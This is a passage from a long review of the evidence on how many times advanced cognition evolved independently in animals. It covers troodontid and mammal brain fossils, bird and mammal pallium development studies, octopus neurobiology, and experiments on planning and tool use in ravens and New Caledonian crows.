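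Troodontids are the best-known candidates for advanced cognition among extinct reptiles. These small, birdlike dinosaurs had the largest brains for their size of any non-avian dinosaur, and in 1982 Dale Russell and Ron Séguin imagined what a descendant with human-like intelligence might have looked like. But troodontids' encephalization quotients (EQs) were about the same as those of ostriches and chickens, and their fossils show no sustained increase in EQ before they died out. Pterosaurs, the flying reptiles, had lower EQs than any living bird. Ichthyosaurs looked like dolphins but had brains of reptilian size and structure.

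The most impressive early relative of mammals is *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing animal that lived about 255 million years ago. Its EQ was three times that of others in its group, but still only 0.52, well below the average for mammals today. It also independently evolved something resembling the mammalian neocortex. Mammals grew larger bodies soon after the extinction 66 million years ago, but their relative brain size began to increase only about 10 million years later.

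*Tyrannosaurus* is a more contentious case. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel used braincase measurements and data from living birds and reptiles to estimate that it had about 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, comparable to a baboon. Kai Caspar and colleagues responded in 2024 that she had overestimated how much of the braincase the brain filled and had relied on bird-like neuron densities that might not apply. Their own estimates were much lower, and they argued that neuron counts are a poor guide to the intelligence of extinct animals. Since nobody can test a dinosaur's behaviour, even the higher estimate would not establish that advanced cognition evolved in this lineage. *Tyrannosaurus* also lived only 66 to 68 million years ago, so counting it would make the vertebrate cases somewhat older without placing any of them in the distant past.

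Mussini's search is more convincing for vertebrates than for other animals. Hundreds of thousands of fossil species are known, and palaeontologists have found skulls from many major vertebrate groups. They could still have missed a clever species that existed only briefly, but probably not a large, long-lasting group with dolphin-like brains. The search rules out very little among soft-bodied animals, because an octopus-like animal with an elaborate brain could have lived 250 million years ago without leaving any trace of it.

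### A recent cluster

The dates below are estimates of when advanced cognition arose in each lineage, not when the lineage itself began. They are most certain where fossil skulls record the change in brain size and least certain where they depend entirely on evidence from living species.

| Lineage | Probable origin (million years ago) | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and close relatives | 15–20; an earlier rise in brain size at 35–39 | Fossil braincases | Fairly high for the later rise, moderate for the earlier |
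| Elephants | 8–30 | Fossil braincases | Moderate |
| Old World monkeys and apes | Within the last 18, more than once | Fossil braincases and living species | Moderate |
| South American monkeys | Within the last 27, more than once | Fossil braincases and living species | Moderate |
| Corvids | Within about the last 15 | Limb bones, molecular clocks and living brains | Low to moderate |
| Parrots | 30–40, or within the last 23 | Shared abilities, molecular clocks and living brains | Low to moderate |
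| Octopuses | Within about the last 100; possibly much older | Living brains and body fossils | Low |
| Squid and cuttlefish | Within about the last 66; possibly much older | Living brains and body fossils | Low |

Mussini places every origin of advanced cognition within roughly the last 100 million years, an order-of-magnitude estimate that covers less than a fifth of the time since animals became abundant. The vertebrate origins fall within a period of about 40 million years. The longer figure allows for octopuses, whose dates are the least secure, so the case for a recent cluster is much stronger for birds and mammals than for intelligent animals in general.

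Mussini attributes the cluster to the growing number and variety of species, which gave evolution more starting points over time. He doubts some researchers' proposal that global cooling was the trigger, because parrots probably became clever in the tropics before the cooling. The mass extinction 66 million years ago might have helped both birds and mammals, but tens of millions of years passed before their brains approached modern relative sizes. Whatever the cause, the chance of an origin per million years does not appear to have been constant, which makes it harder to turn the number of origins into a rate.

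## How independent these origins are

Crows, dolphins and octopuses probably all became clever long after their lineages split from ours, so the origins are separate, but separate lineages can still start with a great deal in common. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on one of the brain studies described below, drew a comparison with bird and bat wings, which do the same job but develop in radically different ways in the embryo. Flight evolved separately in birds and bats, but their wings are both forelimbs, with bones inherited from the same early land vertebrate.

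Two clever lineages can likewise share an inheritance at three levels:

- Cell types and genes: both lineages may build their brains from neurons, signalling molecules and developmental genes that their common ancestor already had.
- Brain plan: the ancestor may also have had the same main brain regions, connected in the same way.
- Ability: the ancestor may itself have been clever.

If the common ancestor of two intelligent lineages was itself intelligent, their intelligence has only one origin. If it passed on only the nerve cells or the brain plan, there are two origins, but both lineages inherited the same advantage, and evolving that advantage may have been the unlikely step.

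### Karten, Puelles and the bird brain

Mammals rely on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain, for perception, planning and reasoning. The neocortex is part of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons and has no six-layered sheet. Many of the clusters are in a large structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which lies below a smaller structure, the hyperpallium. According to Quanta Magazine, anatomists in the first half of the 20th century took this anatomy as a sign that birds acted largely by reflex.

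In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections inside the DVR of pigeons and other birds, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. These neurons pass the signals to integrator neurons, which pass them on to output neurons, whose fibres leave the pallium. The three groups are layers of one sheet in mammals but separate clusters in the DVR. Karten argued in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their last common ancestor.

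A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, studied embryos and concluded instead that the neocortex and the DVR had evolved independently. The neocortex grows from the dorsal (upper) part of the embryonic pallium. The DVR grows mostly from the ventral (lower) part, which in mammals produces much of the amygdala and a region that processes smells.

For a long time, genetic studies covered only a few genes, and their results could support either side. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, built on their earlier finding that some chicken neurons use the same genes that mark particular layers of the mammalian neocortex. Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, looked at more of the genes that mark the deep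 layers and found that their activity patterns differed between chicks and mammals.

### Three studies of the chicken brain

In February 2025, *Science* published three papers that compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell, using the activity or control of thousands of genes. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the three-station circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected embryos with a compound that dividing cells take up into their DNA. This marked the neurons born around that time, and the researchers later looked at where those neurons had settled.

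Mice and chicks build the circuit in different orders. In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form before the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus, and integrators form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first. In the chick's hyperpallium, a neuron's birth date had no clear relation to its place in the circuit, even though the hyperpallium was the more obvious place to look for an inherited circuit because it grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. Geckos seem to use two orders, a mammal-like one in the upper pallium and a chick-like one in the DVR, but this result is tentative because it comes from only two or three embryos at each stage.

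Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in 3,123 early-born chick neurons and 3,634 early-born mouse neurons. They pooled the cells and sorted them by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce other neurons' activity, formed four groups, and both species were well represented in each. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three-station chain, formed six groups, four of which came almost entirely from one species. Only one type of chick excitatory neuron closely resembled any in the mouse. It occurs mainly in the mesopallium, which Rueda-Alaña and colleagues place outside the main circuit.

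Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Their argument assumes that animals that inherit a circuit from a common ancestor also keep building it in the same way. They support this with one example, the cerebellum, whose circuits are conserved and develop in the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals. Other biologists count two cell types as homologous, meaning inherited from the same ancestral type, if their gene activity matches, even when they come from different parts of the embryo. On that view, a different building order is weak evidence of separate origins, because development could have changed while the finished circuit stayed the same. The gene activity is better evidence, because most of the excitatory neurons did not match on that measure either.

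The paper's mathematical model adds less evidence. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated randomly connected networks that grew at the rates measured in chicks and mice, and the chick and mouse versions produced similar spontaneous activity. This suggests that circuits built in different orders can function similarly, but not that natural selection made the circuits more alike.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) made the fullest atlas so far of the cell types in a bird's pallium, published first as a preprint and then in *Science* as *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They compared 91,829 cells from adult chickens with cells from mice and lizards, using three matching methods in case one gave misleading results. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had clear counterparts in the mouse, although their proportions and locations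 differed. One type found in a small part of the mouse amygdala is spread throughout the chicken's pallium. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, also matched well.

Elsewhere the excitatory neurons had mostly diverged. The main exception was again the mesopallium, whose neurons resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and in the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath it. The preprint called the match with the deep layers a "homology", while the abstract of the published version says only that the gene activity is "akin". Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and in part of its DVR become more alike late in development, although they start in different places. If that can happen within one brain, similar adult neurons in two species need not have come from the same ancestral neuron.

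In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when and where genes are active. They trained separate deep-learning models on human, mouse and chicken cells to predict a cell's type from its accessible DNA, then ran the human and mouse models on chicken DNA. The models matched the chicken's non-neuronal cell types to mammalian ones almost one for one. Inhibitory neurons were also highly similar across species, while excitatory neurons had diverged more. The closest match among excitatory neurons was again between the mesopallium and the deep cortical layers. The species share combinations of short sites where regulatory proteins bind, even where the surrounding sequence has changed.

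The three papers are not fully independent, because they share some authors and all use chickens. But *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species* describes a separate comparison with a similar pattern, in which inhibitory neurons matched consistently between chickens and mammals but excitatory neurons did not. Part of the reason may be where the cells form. *From sauropsids to mammals and back* explains that inhibitory neurons in both groups arise below the pallium and migrate up into it, so the pallium could be reorganised without much change to the region that produces these neurons.

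Specialists disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was. Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study and helped to supervise the second, said that "both of them were right; none of them was wrong". Karten was right that the finished circuits are alike. But the new evidence favours Puelles's view that birds and mammals did not inherit them from a common ancestor, which is the point that matters for counting origins.

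Even if Karten was right that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, crow intelligence and ape intelligence would still have separate origins. Chickens, mice and geckos all have versions of the circuit but are not as clever as crows or apes, so the circuit alone is not enough to produce that level of intelligence. Neuron counts also suggest separate origins. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) found that living reptiles have far fewer neurons than birds or mammals of the same body size, and inferred that neuron numbers rose separately in birds and mammals.

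### New comparisons in 2026

He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, put more weight on what vertebrates share. They combined data on about 300,000 forebrain cells across eleven species, from lampreys to humans, and found that the major cell types had stayed recognisable for around 500 million years. Differences between species within one cell type were generally smaller than differences between cell types.

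This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 papers, because it concerns broader categories of neurons. Excitatory neurons in all eleven species resemble one another more than they resemble inhibitory neurons, but that doesn't show that any particular bird neuron corresponds to one in the neocortex. Averaging the activity of related genes, as He and colleagues did, also makes distant species easier to compare but may hide some of the differences. In their data, neurons from the bird's hyperpallium and part of its DVR grouped together and were linked to the DVR of reptiles, which fits earlier evidence that these bird neurons resemble reptilian neurons more than neocortical ones.

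The large regions are probably old too. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) maps the pallium in turtles and geckos. Several regions, including the DVR, were similar enough for the researchers to propose that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals already had them. They did not find in turtles a kind of dividing cell that mammals use to multiply neurons for the neocortex, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had found no clear equivalent in chicks. The ancestor therefore seems to have had a pallium with several distinct territories, which birds and mammals later enlarged and rewired by different methods. Researchers still disagree about how those territories correspond, and Jiménez and colleagues describe three competing schemes.

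### Four features that may be hard to replace

If birds and mammals built their circuits separately, whatever their brains have in common may be a clue to what intelligence requires. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, asked how crows and parrots, with brains of up to about 25 grams, can rival chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams. They proposed four features that clever birds and mammals share:

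- many neurons in the association areas of the pallium, which combine information from different sources;
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control;
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, to the association areas;
- flexible patterns of neural activity that hold information in working memory.

They argue that these features evolved convergently and so may be "hard to replace". If evolution had many equally good ways of producing complex cognition, two lineages would be unlikely to arrive at the same four features.

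The clearest example is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a prefrontal-like area towards the back of the bird forebrain. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes both the NCL and the prefrontal cortex as hubs with strong connections to more specialised regions. Yet the NCL has no layers. Researchers recently found a cortex-like arrangement of layers and columns in birds, but only in sensory areas. Six layers had long seemed essential to advanced cognition, so the comparison also helps show which brain features are unnecessary for it.

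The argument would be stronger with more than two lineages, and with lineages that started with less in common. Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, dopamine neurons and nearly the same set of inhibitory neurons. They may have arrived at similar solutions because these were the easiest to build from those parts, even if others would work equally well. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways of generating an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", but she called the range outside vertebrates "a wild west".

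### The octopus as a more distant case

Octopuses have no pallium, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates may not have had a brain at all. Biologists disagree about how simple that ancestor was. Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, compared genes that lay out the nerve cords of several kinds of worm and other small animals. The patterns varied so much that the team thought centralised nerve cords had probably evolved more than once, from an ancestor with a more diffuse nervous system. By contrast, Tomer, Denes and colleagues (2010), in *Profiling by image registration reveals common origin of annelid mushroom bodies and vertebrate pallium*, studied a marine worm's mushroom bodies, brain structures that insects use for learning. They found that these develop with a similar combination of active genes to the vertebrate pallium,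 and proposed that both descend from one ancestral brain centre. Even if they are right, that centre would have been tiny and simple compared with an octopus's brain.

The octopus nervous system has a very different layout from ours. About two thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in the arms, where a nerve cord in each arm controls many movements locally. Most of the rest are in two large lobes behind the eyes, and a central brain surrounds the gullet. The vertical lobe, a part of that brain, is important for learning. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that repeated stimulation strengthens its synapses (the junctions between neurons) for long periods, as it does in the mammalian hippocampus. So octopuses have a version of a mechanism vertebrates use for memory, in a structure with no known counterpart in vertebrates.

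The octopus genome has a similar mixture of old and new. *The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties* (Albertin, Simakov and colleagues, 2015) found that most of the octopus's genes for development and neurons were much like those of other invertebrates, but two gene families had expanded enormously. One of these, the protocadherins, helps neurons connect correctly. The octopus has 168 protocadherin genes, more than twice as many as mammals, whose own large set evolved separately.

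Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues (2022), in *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain*, found that octopuses and their soft-bodied relatives also evolved many new microRNAs, short molecules that reduce the output of particular genes. The new microRNAs are active mainly in nervous tissue. Zolotarov and colleagues knew of comparable increases only in vertebrates. This is suggestive, but activity in the brain doesn't show that the new microRNAs made octopuses clever. Squid and cuttlefish share many of them, so they may have more to do with building any large nervous system than with octopus intelligence in particular.

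### Eyes, PAX6 and deep homology

Octopuses and humans still share neurons that communicate through synapses, and many of the proteins involved are the same. Their eyes are the textbook case of convergence, since both focus light through a lens onto a retina and their last common ancestor had nothing so complex. But both retinas detect light with opsins, proteins older than either eye. The ancestor probably had at least two types. Octopuses see mainly with one and humans with another, though humans have kept the octopus's type in a few retinal cells that help set the body clock.

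The two kinds of eye also develop under the control of the same gene, PAX6. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fruit fly's version of PAX6 in parts of the embryo that would normally become legs, wings and antennae, and the flies grew extra eyes there. The mouse version of the gene also made the flies grow extra eyes, but they were fly eyes. PAX6 also helps to shape the brain in many animals.

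Separately evolved traits can rely on genes or cell types inherited from a shared ancestor, which biologists call deep homology. Octopus intelligence is therefore not entirely independent of intelligence in birds and cetaceans. But snails, clams and earthworms inherited neurons, opsins and PAX6 from the same ancestor and did not become intelligent, so most of what intelligence requires had to evolve later.

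### Whether neurons evolved twice

Neurons themselves may have evolved more than once. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of beating hairs, have nervous systems, while sponges have none. If sponges split off first from the other animals, neurons could have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies split off first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges had them and lost them.

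Whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first from the other animals is still unsettled. Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, looked at which genes lie on the same chromosomes. Comb jellies kept some arrangements found in the single-celled relatives of animals, while sponges and all other animals shared rearrangements that are very unlikely to reverse. This suggests that comb jellies branched off first. Steenwyk and King (2025), in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, reanalysed gene sequences, and their results favoured sponges.

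The anatomy of comb jellies adds some support for two origins. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) reports that many neurons in a young comb jelly's nerve net are fused together, with no synapses between them. But a single origin followed by a very long period of separate evolution could also explain this.

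Whether neurons evolved once or twice does not affect how independent octopus intelligence is of human intelligence, because octopuses and humans belong to the same branch of animals with neurons. But two origins would suggest that the first step, evolving neurons, is fairly easy, while a single origin would leave that question open.

### Dolphins and primates, crows and parrots

Dolphins and primates inherited much more from their common ancestor, a mammal that already had a six-layered neocortex, as mice and hedgehogs do. Dolphins later modified this inherited structure. Their neocortex is thin for the size of the brain, and layer 4, which in primates receives much of the input from the thalamus, is faint or missing. Fossil braincases show that early whales had small brains for their size, so dolphins evolved their intelligence separately from primates. Dolphins are therefore good evidence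 that intelligence can evolve more than once in mammals with a neocortex, but little evidence of how hard the neocortex itself was to evolve.

Crows and parrots are the most closely related of the clever lineages considered here. Their common ancestor certainly had the bird version of the pallium, and almost certainly an NCL, because pigeons, which branched off earlier, have one. It may also have had an unusually large number of neurons. Kverková and colleagues inferred that neuron numbers increased a second time in birds, in the ancestors of the "core land birds", the group that includes crows and parrots along with owls, hawks and woodpeckers. But most members of that group don't rival great apes in intelligence, so having many neurons probably made high intelligence easier to evolve without guaranteeing it.

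Later changes in the two lineages suggest that each developed its intelligence in its own way, though these changes don't rule out a common ancestor that was already fairly clever. Their brains became large for their bodies in different ways, and parrots also have a specialised route for signals between the pallium and the cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie, 2018) reports that a relay on this route is much larger in parrots than in other birds, including corvids.

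The table grades each pair by how much of the path to advanced cognition the two lineages covered separately.

| Pair | Cell types and genes | Brain plan | Ability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and any clever vertebrate | Neurons, opsins and many developmental genes inherited | Almost entirely separate | Separate | Very high |
| Crows or parrots and any clever mammal | Inhibitory neurons mostly inherited; many excitatory types new | Pallium inherited; main sensory circuits probably separate | Separate | High |
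| Primates and dolphins or elephants | Almost all inherited | Inherited, including the neocortex | Separate | Moderate |
| Crows and parrots | Almost all inherited | Inherited, including the NCL | Probably separate, from a possibly capable ancestor | Low to moderate |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Almost all inherited | Largely inherited | Uncertain | Low |

The number of origins is most likely to change because of cases in the two lowest grades. If the common ancestor of crows and parrots had already reached the intelligence of great apes, the two groups would count as one case, and the same goes for octopuses and cuttlefish. The higher grades are more certain because they do not depend on guesses about how an extinct animal behaved. Neither the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans nor the small-brained ancestor of birds and mammals could plausibly have had the abilities of a crow.

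## What crows, ravens and parrots can do

Most of the evidence on the abilities of crows and parrots comes from experiments on a few captive birds at a time. The best-known study of planning in ravens used five birds, and some studies of abstract thinking in crows used two. These birds count as evidence that intelligence evolved separately only if they solve unfamiliar problems flexibly, at roughly the level of great apes. But a bird can also succeed because its species inherited a behaviour that suits the task, or because it has learned which action brings food, as nearly all animals can. Most disputes in this field are about whether an experiment has made those two explanations unlikely.

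### Planning in ravens

The earlier evidence that birds plan came from jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues found that western scrub-jays stored food in the evening in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Sceptics replied that jays may have an inherited ability to store food without being able to plan in general. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on two things they don't normally do in the wild, using a tool and trading with people (*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, 2017).

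In the tool task, each raven had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size would release food from a box, and could also find out that some other objects would not. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, an experimenter offered it a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The box came back 15 minutes after the raven chose one. In the trading task, the ravens had 35 trials to learn that they could trade a particular token for food. Someone who had never traded with them then offered the tray, and the trading partner appeared 15 minutes later.

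Kabadayi and Osvath varied the delay and sometimes added a small piece of food to the tray. The raven could eat this food at once if it gave up the tool or token. Four ravens took part in each task, but one did not take part in the later tool experiments because it had found a way to open the box without the stone.

| Experiment | Delay | Chose the stone | Chose the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
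| 1 | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 | 25% |
| 2 | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 | 25% |
| 3, with a small reward on the tray | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 | 20% |
| 4, with a small reward on the tray | Almost none | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 20% |

When the tray held the small reward but no tool or token, the ravens took the reward every time. They gave it up for a tool or token less often when they would have to wait for the better food, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as a sign that the birds were considering how far off that food was. In the first experiment, the five ravens made eight first choices, because three birds did both tasks, and all eight were correct. Four of the five also went on to get the food in their first task, before they had experienced the delay in either one.

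The ravens did at least as well as apes in similar tool tasks, and better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees at trading. Monkeys had failed tasks of this kind. In Lund University's announcement, Osvath said the results suggested that evolution tends to produce successful traits more than once.

### How learning by reward could produce the same results

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a bird could choose the stone without thinking about the future at all. He simulated the experiment with a model of associative learning, in which an animal links things and actions to the rewards that follow them. The model stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is what the animal has learned to expect from doing something in a given situation, such as picking up a stone when it sees one. The other, *w*, is the value that a thing has acquired because of what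 usually comes after it. After each step, both values move towards the value of whatever came next:

- change in *v* = α × (*u* + *w*ₙₑₓₜ − *v*)
- change in *w* = α × (*u* + *w*ₙₑₓₜ − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of what came next (high for food, zero for a stone or a box), *w*ₙₑₓₜ is its learned value, and α sets the speed of learning. Lind set α at 0.2 and *u* for the good food at 6. If the box starts with no value, its *w* rises to 1.2 the first time a raven gets food from it. The next time the raven takes the stone to the box, the stone acquires a fifth of that, or 0.24, even though it is never food. With practice, the values of both approach 6.

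The model then chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its *v*. Lind gave the small reward a value of 2. Once taking the stone has a value of about 6, the model chooses it about 97% of the time over the small reward and three worthless objects. The model does this only because it has learned to value the stone more, although the choice looks like self-control.

Lind ran the model on 500 simulated birds, with the same training and tests as the real ravens. The model scored well in the first experiment, worse in the third and almost perfectly in the fourth, as the ravens had. In Lind's account, the fourth experiment was easier because a correct choice led to food straight away. But the model did worse than the ravens with the stone, perhaps because the ravens were hand-raised and used to experiments, while the model started with no experience. With the token, the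 ravens' scores fell more than the model's in the third experiment.

The model also weakens the evidence from first choices, because training had already made the stone and token valuable to the ravens and the other objects worthless. The odds against eight correct choices would be about 65,000 to 1 if the ravens were choosing at random, which nobody should have expected after that training.

A simpler version of the model, which learned *v* but not *w*, failed because it could not learn the value of anything more than one step away from food, and it increasingly took the small reward. The ravens therefore needed at least to be able to link several steps, though Lind argues that this ability is common among animals.

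*Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (Hampton, 2019) concluded that the raven experiments do not demonstrate planning. Osvath and Kabadayi had already defended their interpretation in a 2018 reply to other critics. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task it has no inherited predisposition for. Lind's model meets that definition, although it cannot imagine anything.

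Lind found that the same model could reproduce a 2006 study in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later use. The apes scored lower than the ravens in the model too, because they had received less training and had no chance to learn which objects were useless. The objection therefore applies to apes as much as to ravens, and doesn't show that ravens are less capable. But if ordinary learning is enough to pass these tests, passing them is poor evidence that either group evolved anything special. Lind would then have to explain why monkeys fail, since they also learn from rewards. Differences in training, attention or curiosity might explain this, but he did not simulate monkeys.

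### A stricter test with New Caledonian crows

Critics and supporters of the claim that animals plan then worked together on a harder test. For *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues registered their method in advance. Crows learned to use three tools, each with a different device: a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. Because all three tools had brought the crows food, a crow that simply chose a useful object would often choose the wrong one.

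A crow saw one device with meat inside for a minute and then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose from the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could return to the device. The crows practised this sequence only with the tube. In the test they saw the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others, so they had to ignore the stick, which had brought them the most food during practice.

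Nine crows began the training. Three did not learn to use the tools well enough, and two did not master the sequence. The other four had ten test trials each. One chose correctly nine times, two seven times and the fourth three times. Chance would give two correct choices. The crows never chose the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options. The same three birds still did better than chance.

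Young children find this kind of choice difficult. In a 2018 study that Boeckle and colleagues cite, children under five saw a problem and later chose between two objects. They had reason to value both, but only one would solve the problem. The children chose at random, even though they remembered the problem.

Boeckle and colleagues could not completely rule out associative learning. The crows already knew which tool worked with which device, so remembering the platform might have made the stone attractive without any thought of going back. A useful control would be to destroy the device in front of the crow and see whether it still takes the tool. Other researchers criticised the study in *New test, old problems* (2021), and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021). The experiment is still better evidence of planning than the raven study,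 because a fixed preference for one object cannot explain the results, but it depends on three successful birds.

### Ravens on a test designed for apes

A single task may happen to suit one species. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) instead gave ravens a broad set of tests that other researchers had designed to compare chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. They adapted the materials so that the ravens could respond with their beaks. Nine tasks tested physical skills, such as tracking food hidden under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts and working out from a rattle which cup held food. Six tested social skills, such as following a person's gaze or finding food that a person pointed to.

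The eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, although one stopped cooperating during the second round. They did about as well at 4 months as at 16. They were similar to the apes in judging quantities and in reading a person's intentions, slightly worse in tasks about causes and communication, and clearly worse in spatial tasks. The spatial result is odd because ravens hide food in many places and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

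The statistics support rough similarity more than exact equality. Pika and colleagues report that the species' patterns across types of task differed significantly, but the *p*-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In tasks such as gaze following, they found no significant difference between ravens and apes, but they tested only eight ravens and could easily have missed a real difference.

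It is also unclear how much it means to match apes on this battery. In an earlier study, two monkey species, long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, did nearly as well on it as great apes. So the battery may be too easy in some areas, or too dependent on cooperation with people, to distinguish great apes from other clever animals.

Ravens also differ from apes in some tests outside the battery. *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)* describes a task in which an animal can look into tubes before choosing the one with food. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques look less often when they have already seen where the food went. The ravens looked on nearly every trial, whether or not they had seen the food hidden, much as capuchin monkeys had. When they had seen it hidden, however, they usually looked only into the correct tube, so they had noticed where it went.

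The evidence for social intelligence in ravens is stronger. *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in birds?* describes findings that ravens, like primates and hyenas, know about relationships between other members of their species. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether ravens also consider what others can see. Ravens that had learned to look through a peephole hid food while recordings of another raven played next door. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food as if another raven were watching, although none was there. They could not have been reacting to another bird's gaze, but they might have used a rule about open peepholes learned from their own experience.

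### Betty's hook and the tools of wild crows

Shulman and Bostrom's examples of clever animals include Betty, a New Caledonian crow in an Oxford laboratory. In 2002 she was trying to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Her mate had flown off with the hooked wire, so she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used that. She did it again in most later trials. Researchers knew that wild New Caledonian crows made hooks from forked twigs, but didn't know that they bent anything, so Betty seemed to have invented a new solution with an unfamiliar material.

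Field experiments in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) later showed that bending tools is part of the species' natural behaviour. Betty had been caught in the wild, so she may have bent plant stems before she ever saw a wire. Her hook is therefore much weaker evidence that she worked out the solution from scratch, although she still applied the technique to metal and, in follow-up experiments, also straightened material when a task required it.

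Other evidence suggests that making a hook is hard for an animal without such a background. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, notes that children up to five failed the wire task and most did not succeed until they were eight. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks, which are not known to use tools in the wild, also bent wire into hooks, though the rooks had already used ready-made hooks, which may have helped.

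Compound tools are a better test of invention because researchers have not seen wild crows make them. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) gave eight crows a box with food too far inside to reach. All eight readily used a long stick to push it out. The experimenters then replaced the stick with short pieces, such as syringe plungers and hollow syringe barrels. Without a demonstration, four crows fitted two pieces together and used the longer tool to get the food. One of the four, Mango, later joined three and even four pieces.

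The crows may have found the first combination by playing with the pieces, since New Caledonian crows have a strong tendency to push sticks into holes, but they still had to recognise that the result was useful and then make it again. Only one crow, Mango, made the longest tools, so those tools are little evidence about the species as a whole.

Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, tested seven captive crows on tasks that required using one tool to get another, with up to three tools in a row. They point out that this behaviour, which researchers had often taken as a sign of planning or reasoning by analogy, could come from several simpler processes.

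New Caledonian crows' tool use is not entirely inherited. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a 2025 review, basic stick use seems to occur throughout the species, but only crows in some regions cut stepped, barbed tools from pandanus leaves. Captive adults that were good with sticks did not make pandanus tools when given the leaves. Young crows spend a lot of time watching their parents and take a year or longer to make the tools as well as adults do, so social learning probably plays a part.

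Tools are also important to crows in the wild. Troscianko and Rutz (2015), in *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows*, fitted 19 wild crows with miniature cameras and got usable video from ten. Only four used tools on camera, but tool use made up 19% of foraging across all ten birds.

### Whether crows understand causes

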